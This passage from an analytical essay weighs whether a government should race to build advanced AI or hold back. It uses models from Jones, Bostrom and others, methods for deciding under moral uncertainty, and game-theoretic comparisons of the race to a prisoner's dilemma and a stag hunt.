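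Caring more about the future strengthens the effect. In Jones's case with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI doubles lifespans, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. But Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If society could wait 20 years and then adopt a safer version, nearly all future generations would still get longer lives, and only people who died during the wait would miss out. Caring strongly about the future is therefore a reason to build life-extending AI at some point, but gives little reason to hurry.

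### Paying for safety instead of waiting for it

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), a later paper by the same economist, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. It looks at first like a reversal of the earlier paper. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per head in a year.

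How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

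The two papers are compatible. People can accept a large risk for a much longer life and still want to pay a lot to reduce it, just as a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery will pay for a better surgeon. Spending on safety reduces living people's consumption, whereas some of them would die during a delay. By the same arithmetic, avoiding the 8 percentage points of risk that racing adds would be worth $800,000 to each American, or more than nine years of average output per person. A government that cares only about people alive today should therefore spend heavily on safety before it considers either a long pause or a reckless race.

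### From who wins to how soon

Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats the question of which country should lead as outside the paper's scope. To apply the argument to a race, *v* must measure how good the rival's victory would be for people now alive. The main concern in the essay on a Chinese-led future was lost long-run value, not average welfare. Most of that loss would fall on people who don't exist yet, so a person-affecting view could bring *v* close to 1.

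If *v* is 1, who wins makes no difference to people alive today, so all that matters to them is how dangerous AI will be and when it will arrive. With Bostrom's death rate, holding back is worth a delay of up to 3.9 years when *v* is 1, 2.6 years when it is 0.9 and about 1.1 years when it is 0.8. If *v* is below 0.73, racing is better even if holding back causes no delay.

Holding back may cause very little delay if the rival carries on. If a leader is three months ahead and spends those months on safety, it postpones the benefits by at most three months. In the model, that delay is about as bad for living people as half a percentage point of extra risk. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Concern for the dying is therefore a much stronger objection to a long worldwide pause than to one country slowing down.

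A rival might also keep the treatments for its own people. Suppose each side would treat only its own citizens, and both have equal populations. A government that counts only its own citizens would race, putting *v* at about 0.03, because they would live for 40 years if the rival won instead of 1,400. If it counted everyone alive, it would put *v* at 1. Some of the longevity argument's apparent support for racing therefore comes from favoring one's own citizens.

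Oppression counts in full on this view, because its victims would be people who are alive now. If life under the rival were half as good as life under the preferred side, *v* would be 0.5 and racing would pass the test. Longer lives also make the worst regimes worse, because the same people could suffer for centuries under a ruler who never grew old. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that it ignores this possibility, and thought that AI obeying a powerful few could leave everyone else in servitude with no escape.

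Bostrom's practical conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it. They should pause at that point because researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors. In Bostrom's illustrative figures, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year. At those rates, a pause of 3.6 months would cut the 18% risk from racing to about 12.5%, and another year would cut it to about 9%. In one scenario, with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build AGI at once, if possible, and then wait 1.3 years.

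This advice has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, because the leader may not be far enough ahead to pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom himself thinks any lead is only a few months. A government that races on this advice and then can't pause will have taken the extra risk without getting the safety work meant to reduce it.

Binder (2021) points out in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because a rival that had been waiting for its odds to improve might use them to launch sooner.

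Bostrom does not claim that these models settle policy. They leave out future generations and more speculative matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative states, or into secret military projects. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a system of control that later becomes totalitarian. Supporters of racing fear some of these same dangers from a rival.

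### What people alive today care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and answer objections by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. In discussion with readers, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the view on its own but thought it might form part of a better one. Häggström mainly objects to what Bostrom chose to publish at a dangerous time, which doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

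A more damaging objection is that the models count only how long and how well people live, while people also care about other things. Häggström cares about future generations, and he expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Other readers added that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives. He thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want haste for their parents' sake. This covers only relatives who are already alive. A couple who hope to have grandchildren one day, or who want humanity to continue, have a further reason for delay, and no similar reason for haste offsets it.

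Even a modest concern of this kind makes a large difference. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, purely self-interested people would do best to launch after about 9 years, when the risk would be 32%. People willing to make the sacrifice could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%. In the running example, the same sacrifice would raise the longest worthwhile delay from 3.9 years to about 8.

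Readers disagreed about how much people care about the future. One pointed to falling birth rates and to politics that is almost entirely about the living. Another answered that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. The first reader's evidence suggests that people care less about the distant future than about themselves, which hardly anyone denies, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to whether there is a future.

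Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Polls suggest developers lack such agreement even in the United States. Bostrom could answer that nobody asked sick people to consent to a delay either. But if causing harm is worse than allowing it, those who want to race need consent more than those who want to delay.

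Another reader proposed a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anybody would call it monstrous, even though it leaves some survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. That distinction is a weaker defence for a government that races, because it would be pushing the technology forward. Jones acknowledges a similar problem with the models in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would think extinction worse, so they should accept a lower risk.

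People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would change the answer. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would harm them less than waiting ten years would now. Some readers complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and that it leaves out preserving the bodies or brains of the dead for possible revival. Weaker AI could help with the medical research. If Tegmark's tool AI could deliver even part of the benefit, holding back from AGI would harm people alive today much less than these models imply.

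## Deciding under uncertainty between moral theories

The case for racing depends on whether one counts only people alive today or everyone who might ever live, and most officials are not certain of either view. *Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about facts, and philosophers have proposed several methods for acting under it.

Suppose a government's advisers agree on the probabilities in the running example and on what life under the rival would be like. Most people would be prosperous and safe, but they would have no elections and little open debate, and the regime would treat a minority with great cruelty. The advisers disagree about how good such a world would be. Theory A gives great weight to self-government and free inquiry, and puts *v* at 0.6. Theory B counts only how well people's lives go on average, and puts *v* at 0.95. Theory C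 gives suffering so much more weight than happiness that the cruelty outweighs everything else, and puts *v* at −1. All three theories assign 0 to a catastrophe and 1 to the preferred side's victory.

| Theory | Government's confidence | *v* | Racing | Holding back | Racing minus holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 | 0.722 | 0.684 | +0.038 |
| B | 55% | 0.95 | 0.808 | 0.873 | −0.065 |
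| C | 5% | −1 | 0.328 | −0.180 | +0.508 |

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest method, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most plausible. Many people already do this when they try to live as Kantians or utilitarians. Under this method, the government would follow theory B and hold back. The main attraction is that it would not have to compare the stakes across theories.

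The answer can depend on how the government counts theories. Suppose theory B comes in two variants, one in which everyone's well-being counts equally and another in which the well-being of the badly off counts slightly more and *v* is 0.94. If the government divides its 55% confidence in B equally between them, each variant gets 27.5%. Theory A is then the favourite at 40%, so the government should race, even though it is still 55% confident that holding back is better.

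Gustafsson and Torpman, who defended a version of the method in 2014, proposed that two theories count as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. The two variants of B would probably disagree about some health budget, so they would count as separate theories and the government would race. In reply to a similar objection, Gustafsson has argued that if the variants obviously belong together, there must be some principled way of grouping theories, which the method can adopt. That is a fair reply, but we can't apply the method until we have that principle.

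A related method, My Favourite Option, avoids the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right. The government has 55% confidence in holding back and 45% in racing, however finely one divides B. But the method ignores how much is at stake, so its result would be the same if theory C put the rival's victory at −1,000.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives up the method because of what happens when people expect to change their minds. Suppose someone finds two theories equally plausible and knows that a new argument will soon make one of them 60% likely, but not which one. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Following the favoured theory means taking the first option whichever theory the argument supports. If either theory is true, there is a 60%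 chance that the argument will support it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always taking the second option. Someone using the method therefore follows a plan that they know in advance has a lower expected value on both theories.

A government making a series of decisions about AI could fall into the same trap. As its leaders and their moral opinions changed, it might speed up, slow down and speed up again, and end up with a worse result, according to every theory it took seriously, than if it had kept to a steady middle course. Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option and several other methods that avoid comparing stakes across theories.

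### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method that does take stakes into account. *Choiceworthiness* is how good an option is according to a particular theory, and *expected choiceworthiness* is its average across theories, weighted by one's confidence in each. If the three theories in the example share a scale, the advantage of racing is

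0.40 × 0.0376 − 0.55 × 0.0653 + 0.05 × 0.508 = +0.0045

The government should race, by a very small margin. On a shared scale, the method amounts to averaging *v*, which comes to 0.71, just below the threshold of 0.73 from the expected-value test. The government has only 5% confidence in theory C, but C supplies more than half of the case for racing. Without it, the average *v* would be 0.80 and the government would hold back. If A and B keep their relative weights, the government should race only if its confidence in C is above about 4.1%, and few people could say whether their own confidence in such a theory was 3% or 5%.

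The main argument for the method is that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. One objection is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to speak of their chances. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer with a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should be willing to pay 10 cents for the bet.

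They also describe Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about chickens' minds or a moral truth about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Officials who hesitate between 0.6 and 0.95 may be in the same position, unable to tell whether they are unsure what the rival would do or how much it would matter.

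Averaging across theories can favour an option that no theory ranks first. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Susan, who can choose between three medical treatments and doesn't know whether chimpanzee welfare matters. One treatment is best if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. Susan should choose the third, even though she is certain it is not the best. A government unsure whether to race or hold back might similarly look for an option in between.

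Readers who accept Buchak's theory of risk can combine it with this method. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are open to that, as long as people treat risk the same way for moral and factual uncertainty. If the government treats the outcomes and the theories as one large gamble and is moderately cautious, with a *k* of 2, holding back scores 0.562 and racing 0.560. If it is extremely cautious, with a *k* above about 6, racing scores higher again because the government then cares mostly about avoiding the −1 in theory C.

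Moral uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether a government should race. Some people might argue that a government unsure of its values should avoid the risk of extinction because every plausible theory counts extinction as a disaster. But the same reasoning also favors racing, since nearly every theory condemns tyranny. Some philosophers made a similar mistake when they argued that vegetarianism must be the safe choice because no theory forbids it. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that buying meat from happy animals causes more happy animals to exist, which some theories count as good, so avoiding meat carries a moral risk too.

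Several smaller considerations from the same book also affect *v*. Some theories treat relieving suffering as more important than adding happiness, and no reasonable theory treats it as less important, so an uncertain person should give suffering some extra weight. The same reasoning gives some extra weight to family and friends, and to goods such as knowledge, which may matter apart from how people feel. If the rival's world would contain more suffering and less free inquiry, these adjustments all lower *v*, but none of them supports a particular figure.

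### Comparing stakes between theories

The margin of +0.0045 depends on the assumption that a unit of value means the same on all three theories. Theory C covers a range from −1 to 1, whereas A and B run only from 0 to 1. One could instead stretch or shrink each theory so that the gap between its best and worst outcomes is the same. This halves the weight of theory C, and the total becomes

0.40 × 0.0376 − 0.55 × 0.0653 + 0.05 × 0.254 = −0.008

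The government should now hold back, although neither the facts nor its confidence in each theory has changed. It would have to be about 8% confident in C for racing to be the better choice.

Equalizing ranges, which is meant to give every theory equal influence, can give some theories far too much. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% confident in a theory that sorts all acts into permitted and forbidden. Equal ranges make telling a forbidden lie as bad as causing that agony. The person then must not lie to a murderer to save their family, even if their confidence in the second theory is only a millionth of a percent.

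They prefer to equalize the *variance*, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread across all the options, not just the two extremes. They give two arguments. First, a theory that ranks all options equally never affects a decision, so a theory's influence depends on how far it is from such indifference, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures that distance. Second, equal variance gives theories equal voting power, in the sense that a little more confidence in any of them improves the expected decision by the same amount on that theory's own terms.

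The results for the race are below. Each row uses its own units, so only the signs of the totals can be compared across rows.

| How the theories are compared | A | B | C | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.025 | +0.0045 | Race |
| Equal range | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.013 | −0.008 | Hold back |
| Equal variance over the three outcomes | +0.037 | −0.078 | +0.031 | −0.010 | Hold back |
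| Equal variance, with catastrophe listed as three outcomes | +0.037 | −0.075 | +0.040 | +0.002 | Race |
| Equal gap between racing and holding back | +0.40 | −0.55 | +0.05 | −0.10 | Hold back |

The fourth row changes only the list of outcomes, which now names three kinds of catastrophe, all worth 0, instead of one. How finely the list divides catastrophes should not decide whether a country races. *Moral Uncertainty* discusses this sensitivity and relies on a measure of how much of the space of possibilities each option takes up. With a fixed measure, splitting one outcome into three would make no difference, but somebody has to choose the measure. The last row compares the theories only on the choice at hand, which makes all stakes equal by definition and turns the method back into My Favourite Option.

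Another approach uses a part of morality on which two theories agree to put them on a common scale. Suppose theory A agrees with theory B about the value of people's well-being but adds the value of freedom. The rival's victory should then be worth 0.95 on both theories, and the preferred side's victory must be worth about 1.58 on A to keep *v* at 0.6. The stakes on A rise by more than half, and racing's lead grows from 0.0045 to 0.013. This method would not apply if A instead denied that well-being mattered much without freedom.

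Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons mean anything. Gustafsson compares moral theories to currencies with no exchange rate, since a theory does not normally include a way to convert its units into another's. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that people often have firm intuitions about these comparisons. They suggest that a theory like utilitarianism is a family of theories that differ only in how much everything matters, and that we should ask how confident to be in each member. This makes the comparison meaningful, but a government would still have to choose among the members of each family. In the running example, it could reach either verdict without being obviously unreasonable.

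### Theories with enormous stakes

When stakes count, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the decision, a problem philosophers call *fanaticism*. If we replace theory C with one in which the rival's victory has a value of −1,000, and keep the relative weights of A and B, racing is the better choice as long as the government's confidence in the new theory is above about 1 in 13,000.

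The problem works in both directions. A theory that values catastrophe at −1,000 and gives little weight to who wins would favour holding back just as strongly. It would cancel out the theory on which a rival victory is very bad if the government were about 3.7 times as confident in the first theory as in the second. So the decision depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, neither of which anyone can estimate.

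The method fails when the stakes are infinite. Suppose one theory forbids any increase in the risk of killing innocent people, whatever the benefits, and another forbids any surrender to tyranny, whatever the consequences. If racing is infinitely wrong on the first theory and holding back is infinitely wrong on the second, a government with any confidence in both cannot choose between the two options by averaging. It could give such theories zero confidence, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that would be dogmatic, because a person with zero confidence in a theory could never come to believe it, even if God announced that it was true.

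Their main answer is that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty. Nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory way of handling that possibility either. Any solution for factual uncertainty should also work for moral uncertainty. This defends the comparison between the two kinds of uncertainty, but it gives a government no way to decide until a solution is found.

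They also suggest that a theory with an absolute prohibition may only rank options, without implying that one is infinitely worse than another. One could then apply the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats. This would give the theory some influence without letting it override the others. They also suggest splitting one's confidence between different ways of comparing stakes across theories, including some on which the absolute prohibition has ordinary stakes.

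### Population size

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that fanaticism can arise even among standard views about the value of creating people. On the *total view*, a world is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. On the *average view*, only the average matters, and on a person-affecting view, extra future people add nothing. As the possible future population grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the stakes on the other two approach a ceiling. Anyone who maximizes expected value across the theories must therefore side with the total view once the possible population is large enough, however little they believe it.

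Greaves and Ord check whether this would happen with realistic numbers. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion people in each century, and people alive now could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to make imminent extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000. If a year of a living person's life counts equally on both views, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. The sacrifice is then justified even for someone with only about 1% as much confidence in the total view as in the person-affecting view.

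Under the same assumptions, suppose both winners would be equally good but holding back would delay life-extending medicine by ten years. In Bostrom's model, racing then gives each living person about 158 more years of expected life, or roughly 1.3 trillion years in all. On the total view, the extra 8 percentage points of risk from racing reduces expected life by about 560 trillion years. A government should therefore hold back even if it is only 1/400 as confident in the total view as in the person-affecting one.

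That calculation removes the argument from delay, but the argument about who wins remains because, with *v* at 0.6, racing still has the higher expected value on the total view. Greaves and Ord's result means that the total view determines the decision, but it doesn't settle what that view implies about the rival.

The view that determines the decision may also be a slightly different one. On a *critical-level view*, adding a person makes the world better if their life is above some positive level and worse if it is below that level, even if the life is worth living. Greaves and Ord find that confidence in several such views works like confidence in a single one with an averaged level. Suppose the preferred side would produce lives at level 10 and the rival an equal number at level 8. On the total view, *v* is 0.8 and the government should hold back. If it is equally confident in the total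 view and in a critical level of 6, the averaged level is 3. The two futures are then worth 7 and 5 per person, *v* is 0.71, and racing is slightly better.

The effect is much larger if the populations differ in size. On the total view, a rival that filled ten times as many planets with lives at level 1 would produce as much value as the preferred side. With the averaged level of 3, the rival's victory would be nearly three times as bad as the preferred side's would be good.

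Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as evidence against averaging across theories. The result also depends on comparing the views by their shared content. If one equalizes variance instead, the total view overpowers the others only in some cases, and only on some versions of the method.

### A parliament of theories

Another method is meant to keep theories with enormous stakes from dominating the decision. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom suggested this method in 2006, and Bostrom (2009) describes it as a metaphor that is "a bit under-determined" but seems to get things roughly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes the method more definite.

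In the running example, the parliament has 40 delegates for theory A, 55 for B and 5 for C. Under ordinary majority voting, B's delegates would win every time and have no reason to bargain with the others. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon realize this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they believe in the lottery.

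Without a deal, the delegates would expect a 45% chance of racing and a 55% chance of holding back. Suppose someone proposes a guarded slowdown, in which the preferred side trains its most dangerous systems more slowly but tightens controls on the chips its rival needs. Say this carries a 13% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 55% chance that the preferred side wins.

| | Value on theory A | Value on theory B | Value on theory C |
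|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.328 |
| Holding back | 0.684 | 0.873 | −0.180 |
| Lottery between the two | 0.701 | 0.844 | 0.049 |
| Guarded slowdown | 0.713 | 0.850 | 0.087 |

The slowdown is nobody's first choice, but all the delegates prefer it to the lottery, so they have reason to agree on it. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness on a shared scale would favour it too. The two methods would disagree if the slowdown were slightly worse, with a 13.5% risk and a 53% chance of winning. Every delegate would still prefer it to the lottery, but racing would have the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 0.749 to 0.748. Newberry and Ord consider this willingness to compromise an advantage of the parliament, because averaging tends to favour extreme options.

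Delegates can also trade votes across decisions. The five delegates for theory C care far more about preventing a cruel and permanent regime than about how fast the preferred side moves. They could support B's delegates on other matters in return for safeguards that would bind whoever won, such as limits on the use of AI in policing.

The parliament doesn't need to compare stakes between theories, and a theory cannot gain seats by raising its stakes. If theory C put the rival's victory at −1,000, it would still have five delegates. Splitting B into variants also changes nothing, because the delegates for both variants would vote the same way.

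Despite these advantages, the result can depend on the order of the votes if the delegates vote on two options at a time. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats, and the government can race, hold back or seek a worldwide pause. The first group of delegates prefers racing, then holding back, then a pause. The second prefers holding back, then a pause, then racing. The third prefers a pause, then racing, then holding back, because it would rather race than let the rival win. Two thirds of the parliament then prefer racing to holding back, two thirds prefer holding back to a pause, and two thirds prefer a pause to racing.

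A parliament that considers each decision separately can also make a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory, because it can't trade a minor concession today for a major one later. Considering all decisions together would solve this, but no one could work out what the delegates would agree on. Newberry and Ord accept that such problems push people back towards averaging. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any method must be too reckless or too timid about tiny chances of huge stakes, or inconsistent from one choice to the next.

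The method also leaves the voting rules open, and political theorists have never agreed on the best rules for real parliaments. In the decision about whether to race, the outcome depends heavily on who may propose options. The delegates could compromise on a guarded slowdown only because someone had put one on the agenda.

### Keeping options open

When a choice depends on an unanswered moral question, one response is to answer the question first. *Moral Uncertainty* shows how to calculate what the answer is worth, which is more than nothing only if it might change what you do. In one example, a foundation must choose between funding malaria nets and improving conditions for hens, and is 99% confident that the hens' conditions don't matter. It should still be willing to spend 27% of its budget to find out for certain, because improving those conditions would be enormously valuable if they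 did matter.

On the shared scale, a government in the running example would race if it learned nothing more. If it could discover which theory was true before choosing, it would hold back in the 55% of cases where B was true, and its expected result would rise from 0.749 to 0.785. To get that answer, it should be willing to accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 4.6% during the inquiry. A government that would race whatever it learned should accept no such risk.

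Bostrom made a broader version of this argument in his 2013 paper on existential risk. Our present understanding of value may be badly confused, and we may not yet know what would be a great success for humanity. If so, it is very valuable to preserve and improve people's ability to recognize what is good and to steer the future towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability. This *option-value* argument is attractive because it doesn't require choosing between theories A, B and C. Even someone with no idea which is right has a reason to keep civilization going until people know more.

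The argument seems to favour holding back, since a government that holds back can still change its mind, whereas the destruction of civilization is irreversible. But waiting can also close options, because the rival may take a permanent lead while the preferred side reflects. Suppose that after a year's wait the government can still race, but its chance of winning has fallen from 70% to 60%, and the wait itself adds no danger. If the government learns during that year which theory is true, the expected result is 0.764, which is better than racing at once. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as the preferred side would still have more than about a 45% chance of winning after a late start.

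However, a year of philosophy is unlikely to reveal the truth about morality. With a late chance of 60%, the government would need about a 24% chance of settling the question within the year to justify the wait for this reason alone. Most moral disputes have lasted much longer than a year. The wait would be easier to defend if it also produced safety research or better evidence about how the rival would behave.

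A locked-in winner would also end humanity's options, and that includes the preferred side. A well-meaning government that made its own values permanent would leave later generations no more able to correct its mistakes than a cruel one would. Let *a* be the chance that the future stays open to correction if the preferred side wins, and *b* the chance that it does if the rival wins. As in the maxipok test, racing gives a better chance of an open future only if

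*b* is less than about 0.73 × *a*

If each side has a 50% chance of leaving the future open after winning, the overall chance that it stays open is 41% if the government races and 45% if it holds back. If the preferred side's chance is 80% and the rival's is 50%, racing gives the higher overall chance, 58% compared with 56%. Supporters of racing can therefore use Bostrom's argument too, but they have to show that their own side would give up power, or at least allow others to take it away, and not just that it promises to govern well.

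It also matters whether later people would use an open future well, and the doubts about convergence make that uncertain. Suppose they have a 30% chance of creating a future worth 1 and otherwise end up with one worth 0.4. The open future is then worth 0.58, slightly less than a permanent regime worth 0.6. Openness is better only if the chance of the good outcome is above a third. Someone pessimistic about human motives could reasonably prefer a decent permanent regime.

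Keeping options open helps least against the futures that people fear most. Ending the cruelty that worries supporters of theory C would take power, and the people with power would be the ones responsible for the cruelty. Bostrom's argument is about humanity as a whole, but particular people hold the options, and they may not be the ones who need them. Keeping options open also does nothing for people who die before anyone acts on what later generations discover.

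The figures may already include some of the value of keeping options open. If an adviser put *v* at 0.6 after considering the chance of later reform, adding a bonus for openness would count that chance twice. The bonus is legitimate only if the adviser chose the original figure on the assumption that the rival's world would never change, or that the adviser's present moral views would never need correcting.

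Option value is a stronger argument for limiting what any winner can do than for choosing a winner. If limits on permanent rule raised the chance of an open future from 50% to 80% whichever side won, the overall chance would rise from 45% to 72% for a government that held back, and from 41% to 66% for one that raced. Both gains are several times larger than the difference between racing and holding back. Limits that applied only to the rival would achieve less, and the rival would have little reason to accept them.

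## Risk aversion when the rival also chooses

The running example's figures allow for the rival's response, but they leave out that the rival faces the same decision. Its leaders would die in a catastrophe too, so they might hold back if they expected the preferred side to hold back, and race otherwise.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think the race is unavoidable often call it a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if both had kept silent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives nuclear weapons as an example. Building them costs 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from the other, so it gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything, and each ends up at −1.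 Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build, even though both would have stayed at 0 if neither had.

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help and the rabbit if the other won't. The post compares this to nuclear war between two powers that can both retaliate. Peace is worth 0 and striking a peaceful enemy is worth −2 because of the retaliation, so a country that expects peace will keep it. A country that expects an attack will also strike, because weakening the enemy's forces improves its own outcome from −5 to −4. Peace and war are both *equilibria*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

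In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break a treaty even when it is sure the other will keep it, whereas in a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the treaty when it is sure the other will.

### When mutual restraint is stable

To find out which game the AI race resembles, the post supposes that two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Winning with the AI under control is worth *W*, and losing to a rival's controlled AI is as bad as winning is good, so it is worth −*W*. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer a loss of *D*. Let *q* now stand for the probability of that. If both sides build, each has an even chance of getting there first. One side's expected results are then

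| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D* |
| Build | (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D* | −*q* × *D* |

If the rival pauses, building is worse than pausing once *q* × *D* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. On this model, the threshold is that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

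One reader thought that might be the case, since a winner could use all the resources of the reachable universe to pursue its own values. The reader doubted that real leaders think that way, but added that a leader who expects AI to cure ageing has a personal reason to value winning very highly. The post's author replied that company heads might think like this, but most government officials don't.

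Risk aversion lowers the threshold for *q* above which building against a paused rival is a bad bet. With diminishing marginal value, the gain from winning shrinks relative to the loss from catastrophe, so *D* becomes a larger multiple of *W*. Buchak's risk-weighted theory also lowers the threshold, even if *D* and *W* stay the same. With a *k* of 2 and *D* at 9*W*, it falls from 10% to about 5%. But the agreement is stable only if both sides want to keep it, so *q* must exceed the less cautious side's threshold. If the rival maximizes expected value, it would still break the agreement at a 7% risk, however cautious the preferred side is.

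### Why caution needs assurance

The table's second column, where the rival builds, is less encouraging. The danger is the same whether the preferred side builds or pauses, so the term *q* × *D* appears in both cases. The two choices differ only in the chance of winning, so building is better at any *q* below 100%, however risk-averse the preferred side is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its account of the race on this kind of cancellation. The harm from a disaster falls on every player, so it drops out of each one's comparison, and the fear of coming second decides whether to build.

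A government usually won't know what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival equally likely to build or pause. Averaging the two columns, building is still the better choice until

*q* > 2*W* / (2*W* + *D*)

With *D* at 9*W*, this is about 18%. If the risk of doom is between 10% and 18%, each side would keep an agreement it trusted the other to keep, but a side that thinks the other is equally likely to pause or build should build. Pausing is better only if the chance that the rival will pause is above (1 − *q*) × *W* / (*q* × *D*). At a 12% risk of doom, the government must be 81% confident that the rival will pause. At 15% it must be 63% confident, and at 30% only 26%.

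Both thresholds depend on how bad the rival's victory would be. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the present state of the world lies halfway between the two victories on the running example's scale. When *v* is 0.6, the present state is worth 0.8, so winning adds 0.2 and catastrophe takes away 0.8.

| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Loss from doom (*D*) | Mutual restraint is stable above | Pausing is better on even odds above |
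|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99*W* | 1% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 9*W* | 10% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 4*W* | 20% | 33% |
| 0 | *W* | 50% | 67% |

The post calls a *D* of 9*W* conservative and 99*W* plausible. But a *D* of 99*W* means that the rival's future would be 98% as good as the preferred side's, and hardly anyone who wants to race believes that. At a *v* of 0.6 and an 18% risk of doom, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma for two sides that maximize expected value. If both have a *k* of 2, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes about 11%, but neither side should pause on even odds that the other will until the risk reaches about 19%. At 18%, then, a cautious side should prefer a treaty with inspections, but without one it should build, by a narrow margin.

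The post points out that the first threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a side that trusts its rival to pause doesn't expect to lose. But the second threshold, the risk at which a side should pause on even odds, would rise from 18% to 25% if losing were three times as bad as winning is good, with *D* still at 9*W*. People who dread a rival's tyranny can therefore still have reason to keep a treaty, though they need stronger evidence that the rival is keeping it.

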